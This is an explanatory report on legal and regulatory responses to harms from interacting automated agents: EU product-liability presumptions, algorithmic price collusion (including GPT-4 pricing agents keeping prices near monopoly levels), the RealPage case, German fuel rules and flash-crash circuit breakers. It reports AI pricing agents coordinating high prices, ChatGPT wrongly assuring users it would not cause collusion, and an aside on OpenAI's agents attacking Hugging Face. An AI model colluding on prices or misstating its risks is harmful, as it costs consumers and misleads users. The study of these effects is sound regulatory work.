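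The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the main product defective and the main product's manufacturer connected it or agreed to the connection. It is unclear whether a manufacturer has agreed to a connection that its agent made by itself. Anita Srinivasan raises a similar difficulty with American law on component parts, which assumes that somebody chose the parts in advance. A court could avoid this difficulty by focusing on the earlier decision by a person at the broker to let the agent pick its own tools.

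Articles 9 and 10 make it easier to prove a case:

- **Disclosure:** once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence that it holds.
- **Presumed defect:** if the defendant fails to hand over such evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
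- **Technical complexity:** if the claimant still faces excessive difficulty because the technology is complex, and shows that a defect or its causal role is likely, the court presumes whichever of these the claimant cannot prove.

The defendant can rebut each presumption. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover all of it from any one of them. A company cannot reduce what it owes the claimant by showing that an outsider also contributed to the damage.

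These rules help less if the companies kept no records, because a defendant only has to disclose evidence it has. If another law required the product to keep logs and the product didn't, the claimant can use that failure to have the defect presumed. But the AI Act requires automatic logs only for high-risk systems, and ordering lunch is not a high-risk use. The guest would have to rely on the presumption for technical complexity instead, and would first need evidence showing that a defect was likely.

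For some years, products in the same chain may also fall under different rules. If the broker's agent went on the market in 2025 and the London tool in 2027, the Directive would cover only the tool, unless the agent had since changed substantially. The 1985 directive, which still governs older products, left it unclear whether software counts as a product.

### Can courts manage without a full record?

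There is a good case that ordinary law can adapt. Courts have long handled accidents involving several companies without reconstructing every step. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. Because he had been unconscious, he could not know which of the doctors and nurses had hurt him. California's Supreme Court let him proceed against all of them and left them to explain what had happened, since only they could know. A person harmed by a chain of agents is in a similar position. If courts followed *Ybarra*, companies would have a strong reason to keep good logs, because a company without them could not clear itself.

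Contracts can also establish liability in many of these cases. A broker that promises a result is liable if it doesn't deliver, even if nobody can explain the failure. The claim therefore doesn't depend on finding the decisive mistake, which AI tools did poorly even with complete laboratory logs. The broker can in turn require logs and insurance from the companies whose tools its agent uses.

Anita Srinivasan argues, by contrast, that claimants often won't reach that stage, because exchanges between agents are typically opaque and unlogged, and a deployer may not know which other agents worked on its behalf. Without a record of each handoff, she writes, a claimant will find it nearly impossible to show which agent caused the harm, and a court will have no basis for dividing the fault. She wants the law to require such records, and she suggests that courts presume the developer of the delegating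 agent is primarily responsible. In this example, that would be the developer of the caterer's or the broker's agent, depending on which handoff the court considered decisive.

She overstates the problem for chains like the caterer's. The caterer knows the broker and the guest knows the caterer, so each has at least one company to sue, and that company has its own reasons to find out who else was involved. Her argument is much stronger for agents that meet on the open internet. *Ybarra* helped a patient who could name everyone in the operating room. If a stranger's agent corrupts a shared file and nobody can trace the agent's owner, a court has no one to shift the burden of proof to.

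Damages claims also work poorly for small losses. If a misunderstanding between shopping agents costs 100,000 people $30 each, the total is $3 million, but no individual will pay an expert to read the logs. A class action could combine the claims if the shoppers could show that the same fault harmed them all. They would also have to notice the loss, which is unlikely if they only paid a little too much.

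## Pricing algorithms: collective harm without an agreement

Competition law has long dealt with losses that are small for each customer but large in total, typically from cartels, in which rival firms agree to keep prices high. Pricing algorithms can produce the same high prices without any agreement, by reacting to each other. Economists call this *algorithmic collusion*, even when nobody planned it. The resulting prices look ordinary, unlike the $23 million price reached in the booksellers' spiral.

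### Why a price cut stops paying

Suppose two firms sell similar products that cost $1 each to make, and each can see the other's price. The table shows their profits per round under a market model used in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), scaled to 100 potential buyers.

| Prices | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
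|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | $22.29 | $22.29 |
| Both charge $1.92 | $33.75 | $33.75 |
| First firm cuts to $1.66, second stays at $1.92 | about $41 | about $20 |

The model assumes that if the firms charge p₁ and p₂, the first one sells

100 × e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

units. At $1.47, neither firm can earn more by changing its price alone, so this is the competitive level. A single owner of both firms would charge $1.92.

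If the second firm never reacted, the first would cut its price to $1.66 and earn about $7 more every round. But if the second firm responds in the next round by dropping its price to $1.47, the first firm's best option is to charge $1.47 too, and its profit is then about $11 lower than before the cut. One round of retaliation therefore loses the first firm more than it gained from the cut, provided it values a dollar next round at more than about 65 cents today. If both firms expect retaliation, neither cuts its price, and the price stays at $1.92 without any communication between them.

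Calvano and colleagues tested whether software would learn this by itself. Their programs set prices using *Q-learning*, a trial-and-error learning method. Each program keeps a score for every price it could charge, given the most recent prices. It usually picks the price with the best score, sometimes tries another at random, and then adjusts the chosen price's score based on the resulting profit. The score also reflects profit in later rounds, so a price cut that earns more at first but starts a price war ends up with a low score.

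The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to the high price. This also happened when the firms had different costs or faced different demand, when more firms competed, and when the market was less predictable.

As with the booksellers, a test against a rival with a fixed price would probably have missed this. A well-trained program should learn to undercut a rival that stays at $1.92, so it would look competitive.

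The main objection to the experiment is that real firms may not use such programs. Q-learning needs a long and expensive training period, and competitors who understand the program can exploit it. Small changes in design matter too. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) cites work by Asker and colleagues in which telling the programs that lower prices sell more goods substantially changed the outcome. Calvano and colleagues therefore showed that pricing programs can collude without communicating, but not that they do so in real markets.

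### Language models and the price war they avoid

Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models, which need no special training to set a price. Two agents built on GPT-4 set prices in the same market for 300 rounds. Each received both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit, and could leave notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or of its competitor being a computer.

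Fish and colleagues ran two versions of the instructions 21 times each. In one, they told the agent not to take actions that "undermine profitability". In the other, they pointed out that charging less than the competitor usually leads to more sales. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to clearly higher prices and brought the two firms close to monopoly profits. A business owner could easily have written either version without thinking about competition law.

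To find out why the agents kept prices up, the researchers went back to earlier rounds, replaced an agent's notes with advice to avoid a price war, and let it set its price again. It charged about 4 cents more on average, or 5 per cent of the markup a monopolist would add to the $1 cost. Notes that advised undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount.

The evidence of retaliation is weaker. With the first version of the instructions, a 10-cent cut by one agent was associated with a cut of only about 1 cent by the other in the next round, much milder than the drop to $1.47 in the example above. With the second version, the response was even smaller. The agents may have kept prices high mostly because they avoided price wars, without either posing much of a threat to the other. Prices with the first version also sometimes exceeded $1.92, which costs both firms money and looks more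 like a mistake than successful collusion.

Testing one agent alone would not have revealed the problem. In a separate trial, GPT-4 set prices for a monopoly and came close to the profit-maximizing price, as a good pricing tool should. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether using it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered no.

GPT-4 is an old model and the market was very simple, but the latest version of the study, from August 2026, includes runs with GPT-5.2. The typical price in those runs was $1.72, still about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. The results also held when the firms used different pricing agents. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found a related effect in a game where firms choose how much to sell instead of what to charge: the agents divided the market, each concentrating on different goods.

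Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu (Alibaba's second-hand marketplace) as early adopters of generative AI for pricing. This does not show that any of them overcharges as a result.

### Two petrol stations, one algorithm or two

The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, because the country collects the necessary data. Since 2013, petrol stations there have had to report price changes almost immediately to the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels, part of the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority. The unit passes the prices on to apps that help drivers find cheap petrol. Researchers can also use the data to see how every station in a town responded to every other, and in what order. For prices, this record is close to the interaction log that the investigators of OpenAI's agents had to piece together.

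Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used such data to study pricing software that became widely available to German stations in 2017. The data did not show which stations had bought the software, so the researchers looked for abrupt changes in stations' behaviour, such as how often they changed prices or how quickly they responded to a rival. Most of these changes happened around the time the software was spreading, which suggests that the method was identifying stations that had adopted it.

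Simply comparing stations with and without the software could still mislead, because a station might buy it when business was already changing, and its margin (the pump price minus the cost of the fuel) might have risen anyway. Assad and colleagues therefore relied on decisions by the brands' headquarters. If a brand rolls out software across the country, its station in a particular town becomes more likely to get it, for reasons that have little to do with that town.

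| Local market | What happened to margins |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No increase |
| Two stations, one adopts | No increase |
| Two stations, both adopt | Increase |

In the 2020 working paper, the increase where both stations adopted was 28 per cent.

Margins rose only where two competing stations both used the software, as one would expect if it had softened competition between them. If the software had merely predicted demand better, margins should also have risen at stations without competitors and at stations whose only competitor had not adopted it.

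The study has weaknesses. Assad and colleagues inferred from stations' behaviour which ones had adopted the software, and could not examine the software itself, so some stations may be in the wrong group. A headquarters that buys pricing software may change its pricing policy in other ways at the same time. If two neighbouring stations bought from the same supplier, the supplier could have linked their prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the study's authors, discuss this possibility in a shorter article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They conclude that the software "may have softened competition".

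Academics found this pattern, although the authority had the same price data. A duty to report data doesn't guarantee that anyone will look for a particular kind of harm in it. In another area, public procurement, a German draft law would let the Bundeskartellamt search data for signs of rigged bids even if it has no reason to suspect a particular firm, according to the law firm SZA's *Major Developments in German Competition Law in the First Half of 2026* (2026).

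### The agreement that cartel law looks for

High margins are not illegal in themselves. EU law prohibits agreements between competitors. It also prohibits *concerted practices*, in which firms knowingly cooperate without reaching an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, requires a contract, combination or conspiracy. Both laws allow a firm to watch its rivals' prices and respond on its own. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), the US Supreme Court said that keeping prices high in this way in a concentrated market is "not in itself unlawful".

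This rule makes sense because a petrol station can hardly avoid noticing the price across the road, and a court could not sensibly order it to set prices as if it hadn't. The rule mattered less when people watched and responded to each other's prices by hand, because they were slower and less consistent than software.

US officials have warned companies not to blame their software. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". His warning puts pressure on a company that cannot explain a suspicious arrangement. But the firms may not have arranged anything if each chose its own software and the programs then adapted to each other.

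### RealPage and the landlords' shared software

The law is much better equipped to deal with competitors that share a pricing provider. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued it in August 2024 and added six property managers to the case in January 2025. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out two kinds of unlawful agreement. In the first, landlords agreed to share confidential data, such as new leases and expected vacancies, through RealPage. In the second, each landlord agreed to use software that it and RealPage both knew would align rents among competitors.

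The landlords did not need a direct agreement with each other, because each had a contract with RealPage. Competing landlords also discussed pricing at meetings that RealPage hosted, and the software contained "guardrails" that, according to the department, tended to push rents higher than a competitive market would.

North Carolina's attorney general alleges that landlords used RealPage's software to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

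RealPage settled with the department in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing, and a federal judge approved the deal in May 2026. The main terms are:

- When it recommends a rent, the software may generally use only the landlord's own data and public information.
- RealPage may train its models on other landlords' confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
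- Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and any limit on price changes must restrict increases as much as decreases.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the department can extend by up to 18 months.

Renters brought their own lawsuits. On 15 October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 property companies, which deny wrongdoing. The settlements do not cover RealPage, and the case against it and the other remaining defendants continues, according to Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*. A headline in the trade publication Multifamily Dive, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026), could therefore mislead readers into thinking that the litigation is over.

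The federal settlement's data limits would prevent competitors from pooling confidential data, but they would not prevent two landlords' separate agents from adapting to each other's advertised rents. The agents that Fish and colleagues tested also used only public prices and their own firm's results, which is the kind of information the settlement still allows.

### California and New York

Two states have since written rules for pricing software. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers any *common pricing algorithm*, meaning a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing someone into adopting the algorithm's recommended price. It also makes claims easier to bring, because a complaint no longer has to include facts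 that tend to rule out independent action.

That last change helps a claimant reach the stage where a court can order companies to hand over records, but the claimant still has to prove an agreement or coercion at trial. Two shops that independently buy the same pricing agent have not necessarily agreed to anything with each other.

New York's law, which took effect in December 2025, prohibits landlords from knowingly or recklessly using software that gathers rents, vacancies or lease dates from two or more owners or managers, analyses them and recommends terms to a landlord. It covers public as well as confidential data, so it may prohibit software that the federal settlement would allow. RealPage has challenged the law in court as a restriction on free speech. The law applies only to rented homes, so it would not help with petrol, air fares or second-hand goods.

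### Acting on a market when no firm has broken the law

A *remedy without infringement* is a measure that an authority may impose on a market or group of firms even if no one has broken a rule. It suits independent pricing algorithms better than cartel law does because the authority must show what is wrong with the market but need not prove that any firm broke the law.

Germany introduced such a power in 2023, in section 32f of its competition act. The Bundeskartellamt must first carry out a *sector inquiry*, a study of a whole industry. If it then finds a significant and continuing disruption of competition, and its other powers seem insufficient, it can order firms to help remedy the disruption. As enacted, the section listed both uniform and coordinated conduct as possible causes of a disruption, so in principle it covers algorithms that settle on high prices independently. The possible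 remedies included a ban on publishing information that makes it easier for firms to act in parallel.

The first case began in March 2025, when the Bundeskartellamt started examining Argus Media and S&P Global, which publish detailed price information that wholesale fuel traders use. According to the law firm Noerr, the authority was concerned that such price indices can make a market so transparent that collusion becomes easier. The indices can let each seller see what the others are doing, as did the price history that Fish and colleagues gave their agents.

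The case has stalled. In April 2026, according to SZA, the Higher Regional Court of Düsseldorf ruled that the two companies did not have to answer the authority's questions until the court had decided their appeals. It had several doubts:

- The authority might not be allowed to make binding requests for information in this kind of case at all.
- Even if competition is disrupted, the two companies might not have to help fix it, because they do not trade in fuel.
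- Making them name the traders who supply their information could violate the protection of journalists' sources.

The Bundeskartellamt has appealed to the Federal Court of Justice and suspended the case in the meantime. Its president, Andreas Mundt, called the delay "very regrettable", according to MLex's *German watchdog stalls fuel investigation after court ruling* (2026).

The first two doubts would matter a great deal in a case about algorithms. If its requests aren't binding, the authority might be unable to obtain the software's instructions or records. A company that writes pricing software for petrol stations doesn't sell petrol either, so the authority might be unable to order it to change its software, even if that were the simplest remedy.

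Parliament had strengthened section 32f from 1 April 2026, as part of a package responding to high fuel prices during the war in Iran, but the court said its doubts also applied to the new version. The same package added section 29a, which forbids refineries and wholesalers with market power from charging prices that unreasonably exceed their costs, and requires them to prove that their prices are reasonable. Under this section, the authority doesn't have to establish how the prices came about, but it does have to judge what fuel should cost, although Mundt has insisted that his agency is "not a pricing authority".

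The UK has had a comparable power for longer. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the Competition and Markets Authority can investigate a whole market and decide whether any of its features prevents, restricts or distorts competition. If so, the authority can order changes, including the sale of part of a business, without finding that anyone broke the law.

A cement investigation is the closest precedent for intervening against independent pricing algorithms. In 2014, after a two-year investigation, the authority's predecessor, the Competition Commission, found that conditions in the British cement market allowed the three largest producers to coordinate. It did not have to prove a cartel. It required one producer to sell a plant. It also made it harder for the producers to follow each other by restricting the publication of market data and banning the general letters in which they announced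 price rises to customers. The UK does not appear to have used this power against learning algorithms yet.

| Law | What someone has to show | Does it cover independent algorithms that use public prices? |
|---|---|---|
| Cartel law (EU and US) | An agreement, or knowing coordination short of one | No |
| California's AB 325 | An agreement involving shared pricing software, or coercion to adopt its price | No |
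| New York's rent law | Knowing or reckless use of software that gathers several landlords' data | Possibly, for homes only |
| Germany's section 32f | A significant and continuing disruption of competition, after a sector inquiry | Yes in principle; the first case is suspended |
| UK market investigations | A feature of the market that harms competition | Yes in principle |

### Is it fair to act against firms that did nothing wrong?

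German business groups have criticized these powers. DIHK, the umbrella body for Germany's chambers of commerce, calls the expanded section 32f "highly problematic" in *Tightening of § 32 f GWB* and argues that only parliament should intervene so broadly in the economy. The wholesalers' association BGA warns in *Novelle von § 32f GWB im Eilverfahren stoppen* (2026) that the change creates legal uncertainty, discourages investment and greatly reduces firms' legal protection.

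They have a point, because a firm can avoid a fine by not joining a cartel, but it can't be sure of avoiding an order under section 32f, which depends partly on what its competitors do. An authority may also misread the market. Margins can rise because of a new tax, a closed refinery or a change in what customers want, and an order based on such a mistake would penalise firms for competing normally.

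The petrol study suggests why a rule about individual conduct would not solve the problem. A station that installs the software does the same thing whether or not its neighbour has it, but margins rise only if both have it. Punishing every station that adopts the software would penalise many whose software did no harm, while punishing only the second to adopt would make liability depend on who bought first. To deal with this harm, authorities need some power that doesn't depend on one firm's guilt.

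That argument justifies mild remedies more easily than drastic ones. Forcing a firm to sell a plant because its software responded sensibly to a rival's is hard to defend. Limiting how quickly firms can respond may be enough. In the two-firm example, a firm that cuts its price to $1.66 earns about $7 extra in the first round, then loses about $11 in a round of retaliation. If the rival had to wait one more round before responding, the firm would earn about $15 extra before losing the same $11, so the cut would be profitable. But a longer price war could make it unprofitable again, and the delay would also hold back the rival's own price cut, which customers would have welcomed.

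Germany's fuel package restricts when petrol stations may raise their prices. The rule applies to every station, whatever software it uses. Rengier and Preetz (2026), in *Tackling High Fuel Prices*, doubt that it will work as intended, because stations may keep prices high through the evening to protect their margins overnight.

Relying on the platform to police algorithmic prices also has problems. The Bundeskartellamt objected when Amazon hid or removed other retailers' offers because it considered their prices too high, SZA reports. Amazon also sells on its own marketplace, so it could use such controls to influence its competitors' prices. The authority ordered Amazon to give up €59 million in gains and said the company may cap other sellers' prices only in exceptional cases, such as price gouging. Amazon could presumably still remove a $23 million textbook, but it would have much less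 freedom to intervene if algorithms had raised an ordinary textbook's price by 10 per cent.

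## Automated trading: a system with shared records and trading halts

Unlike the German fuel authority, stock and futures exchanges can temporarily stop all trading and give regulators a record of which account placed which order. The United States extended both abilities after the *flash crash* of 6 May 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Most of the programs involved were much simpler than AI agents, but the crash was an example of interaction risk on a national scale.

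### From the first sale to the five-second pause

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares.

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. Traders were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m., the value of waiting orders to buy E-minis had dropped from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32, a mutual fund group started selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the value of the shares it held. A New York Times article reprinted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010) named the seller as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas firm.

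The fund used a program designed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Such a program slows down when few people are trading, which seems cautious, but it also speeds up when volume rises because everyone is trying to get out. The sale reached 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale by the same fund, which combined manual trading with programs that also factored in price and time, took more than five hours to reach that number.

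High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much for long, probably bought the first contracts. Then they began selling them, often to each other. In 14 seconds, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Under the 9 per cent rule, 27,000 contracts of extra volume would justify selling about 2,400 more, roughly 12 times the number these traders had added to their holdings.

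| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell too, and the E-mini falls about 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders pass contracts back and forth, and the price falls another 1.7 per cent |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to recover |
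| About 2:51 | The fund's program finishes selling |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices |

The E-mini trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), whose software triggered the pause automatically. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that the software pauses trading when a chain of orders would move the E-mini more than 6 index points, which was then about 0.6 per cent. For five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but could not trade. The exchange then held an auction to set a new starting price.

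The fund kept selling after the pause. Its program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 in the next six minutes, while prices were rising, so the size of the order can't explain the crash by itself. Lower prices had attracted new buyers by then, but those buyers also needed a moment to place their orders.

### When every firm used its own off switch

A second crisis occurred in shares while the E-mini was already recovering. Traders who bought cheap E-minis had been selling shares at the same time to profit from the price difference, which spread the fall to the share market. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy shares had set their programs to pause if prices moved too far. This was a sensible precaution for each firm, since the prices might have been errors.

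But many firms paused at about the same time, and some then left the market. Orders to sell at any price were matched with *stub quotes*, placeholder offers that nobody expects to use, some as low as a penny. One stock opened and closed above $40 but traded at a penny in between, according to SEC testimony that month. More than a quarter of exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of investments and trade like shares, briefly lost more than half their price.

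A test of one firm's off switch would have shown that it worked, because the switch protected the firm as intended. The harm came from so many firms withdrawing from the market at the same time.

Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level. That evening, the exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator, FINRA, agreed to cancel them all. They could do this because the participants had accepted common rules on erroneous trades and the exchanges knew who was on each side of each trade.

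### Five months to explain half an hour

The two agencies published preliminary findings 12 days after the crash (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010, *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*). The full report is dated 30 September, 147 days after it.

The futures side was comparatively easy to reconstruct because all E-mini trading took place on one exchange. This gave the CFTC a nearly complete interaction log, with the buyer's and seller's accounts for each trade, the time, and the order of trades within each second.

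Shares traded on about a dozen exchanges and many private venues, which kept separate records in different formats. Their clocks were not always synchronized, and no common code linked orders that the same customer sent through two brokers. The SEC had no single database, so its staff had to collect and match the records. They also interviewed trading firms to find out why the firms' programs had paused, because order records would not have included the reasons.

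The result did not settle what caused the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes during the crash as they had over the previous three days. They and slower intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. The fast traders' programs may therefore have worked as usual and still contributed to the crash by interacting with the fund's program. The study isn't an independent check of the official account, which relied partly on an early version of it. All four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

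Others put less blame on the fund. Nanex, a market data firm cited by Kirilenko and colleagues, argued that the fund only waited for buyers and never sold by accepting the best available bid. But Menkveld and Yueshen studied the fund's trading and found that half its sell orders were limit orders, which set a minimum price, and half were market orders, which accept whatever price is available. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found that signs of abnormal trading appeared hours before the crash, when the fund's program had not yet started.

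In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with *spoofing*, or misleading other traders by placing orders he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year. The CFTC alleged that his orders had also contributed to the imbalance in the E-mini, but many economists doubt that he played a large part, since his program was apparently off during the steepest fall.

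The exchange could stop the fall without establishing who caused it, because its pause responded to the price. The pause would have worked the same way whether a fund, a spoofer or no single trader was responsible.

### Controls on firms, shares and the whole market

The market already had a *circuit breaker* in 2010, a rule that halts activity across a whole system when a measurement crosses a set limit. Regulators introduced it after the 1987 crash, but it required a fall of at least 10 per cent, and the 2010 fall was slightly smaller. Within weeks of that fall, the SEC described a proposed five-minute pause for any S&P 500 share that moved more than 10 per cent in five minutes. More permanent rules followed over the next few years.

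| Safeguard | What it acts on | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade controls | One firm | A broker must block orders that exceed set financial limits or look like mistakes before they reach an exchange |
| Price bands | One share, on every exchange | Trades must stay near the average price of the last five minutes, usually within 5 per cent for large companies and 10 per cent for most others; if trading is stuck at the limit for 15 seconds, all exchanges pause that share for five minutes |
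| Market-wide halt | All US shares | If the S&P 500 falls 7 or 13 per cent below the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later; at 20 per cent, it stops for the day |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | All US-listed shares and options | Exchanges and brokers report their orders and trades to a central database; it stops nothing |

The pre-trade controls would probably have let the mutual fund's order through. The fund could afford the sale and intended it, so its broker had no obvious mistake to block. The price bands would have prevented trades at a penny, and the 7 per cent threshold would have halted the market, because the S&P 500 was down more than 8 per cent at its lowest point.

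The halts are automatic. The exchanges adopt the rules in advance and the SEC approves them, so nobody has to decide during a crash whether the evidence justifies a halt. Nobody has to show that a trader did something wrong, either. In that respect, a halt resembles a remedy without infringement, although it lasts minutes and every firm can then resume what it was doing.

The Consolidated Audit Trail addresses the problem that delayed the 2010 investigation. It records every order a broker receives and each later change, transfer to another firm, cancellation or trade. Each event has a time stamp, and brokers must generally keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of an official standard. A code identifies the customer, so an investigator can follow one person's orders across several brokers. Reports are due by 8 a.m. on the next trading day.

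The SEC, FINRA and the exchanges can search the database, but only for regulatory purposes, so academics can't look through it for unexpected patterns as Assad and colleagues did with German petrol prices. The database also leaves out futures. If the 2010 crash happened again, investigators would still have to combine the audit trail with the CME's separate records to trace how the fall spread from E-mini futures to shares.

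The European Union relies more on individual exchanges and less on a central system. Under MiFID II, its main law on financial markets, exchanges must be able to halt trading when prices move sharply, but each sets its own thresholds, and no single rule stops trading across the EU. Firms must test their trading programs and be able to cancel all their orders at once. Exchanges must also be able to tell which orders came from a program, which program it was and who was responsible for it, which is almost exactly the information an agent identifier would provide.

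A mistake in May 2022 showed how much still depends on a firm's own controls. A Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion instead. The bank's controls blocked part of it, but the rest went to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. Share prices across Europe briefly fell.

### Two tests of the trading halts

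The price bands had their hardest test on 24 August 2015, when worries about the Chinese economy led to heavy selling as US markets opened. Exchanges paused trading in 471 shares and funds a total of 1,278 times.

Most of these pauses affected exchange-traded funds, and some made the funds harder to price. A fund that holds 500 companies' shares should cost about as much as those shares. If it gets cheaper, traders normally buy the fund and sell the shares until the prices match again. This is risky when they don't know what some of the shares are worth, or when an imminent pause might stop them from selling the fund again. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell about 26 per cent at its worst, while the index was down only about 5 per cent.

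Each pause followed the rule, but the rule applied to each security separately. Pausing a fund and the shares it held at different moments broke the link between their prices. Exchanges later changed how they reopen paused securities, so that a bad price would be less likely to cause another pause.

As the coronavirus spread in 2020, the S&P 500 hit the 7 per cent threshold for a market-wide halt on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March. Each time, all share trading stopped for 15 minutes. A group of exchanges and other firms reviewed the halts and concluded that they had worked as intended. The group found no significant sign of a *magnet effect*, in which traders rush to sell before an expected halt and so trigger it. The exchanges were reviewing their own system, but they had detailed records of the trading.

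The halts did not bring prices back, and on 16 March the index closed nearly 12 per cent down. A five-second halt had been enough in 2010 because investors still thought the shares were worth about as much as before, whereas in 2020 they had good reason to think the shares were worth less. A halt can interrupt programs that are reacting to each other, but it can't undo bad news, and the rule that triggers it can't distinguish between these two causes of a fall.

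### Who pays for the audit trail, and whose names it holds

The Consolidated Audit Trail has had more problems than the trading halts. The SEC adopted the rule requiring it in 2012, but the first company hired to build it lost the job, and brokers only started reporting in 2020, ten years after the crash. By the mid-2020s, it cost more than $200 million a year, several times what its planners had expected.

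In 2023, the SEC approved a plan that let the exchanges pass all of this cost on to brokers. A federal appeals court threw out that decision in July 2025, finding that the SEC had not properly justified it or updated its economic analysis. Investors have also sued over the data collection, arguing that the government needs a warrant or at least a specific suspicion to see every trade they make.

A database of everyone's trades is also a target for hackers. In February 2025, the SEC allowed brokers to stop reporting the names, addresses and birth years of individual US investors. The codes remain, so regulators can still see that one person placed a series of orders and can ask the broker for the name. This compromise could also work for AI agents, because an investigator can trace a pattern without first knowing everyone who took part.

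### What central banks expect from AI agents

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, says in *Agents of change* (2026) that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for less risky work such as research. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* reports a survey finding that 52 per cent of finance firms already use AI agents, but this does not mean that half of finance firms let agents trade.

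Breeden is mainly worried about *herding*, in which many agents respond to the same event in the same way. Suppose 1,000 investors each have an agent with a 5 per cent chance of selling on a given day. If the agents decide independently, about 50 will sell each day, and almost never more than 100. If they all run on the same model and react identically, all 1,000 will sell on one day in 20, on average, and none will sell on the other days. In both cases, a test of any one agent would show that it sells 5 per cent of the time.

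Real agents would fall somewhere in between, because their owners have different goals and give them different information. The Bank of England is trying to find out how much they herd. In an April letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), Breeden rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. She said testing would focus on herding that could make a sell-off worse, according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

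The Bank is experimenting with simulated markets of AI agents, together with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. They want to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding. The simulations may help designers avoid those features, but regulators can't use them to work out how often real agents will meet the conditions that produce herding.

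In her speech on 30 June, Breeden also asked whether markets need new safeguards, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to restrict or halt all trading if faulty AI causes a crash. She presented this as something the simulations could explore, not as a proposal. In August, her superior, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, warned about the risks of the most advanced AI in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026). He wrote as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Three months after Breeden's speech, he went further than she had, judging by the title of *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026).

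It isn't obvious what a circuit breaker just for AI agents would add, since the existing halts already stop everyone, including AI agents. A circuit breaker that stopped only the agents could leave the market to human traders, but if agents were doing most of the buying, it could also remove the buyers, as the firms' own pauses did in 2010. Exchanges would also need to know which orders come from AI agents. The EU's labels for trading programs would help, though they do not distinguish an AI agent from a program that follows a simple rule.

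The FSB's guidance deals with individual firms. The draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), lists 12 practices for financial institutions, covering matters such as the board's responsibilities, testing and human oversight. The practices are not binding, and institutions can choose among them. The final version came out on 15 October, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. It warns that agents may act outside their intended limits and cause "disruption to connected systems", according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

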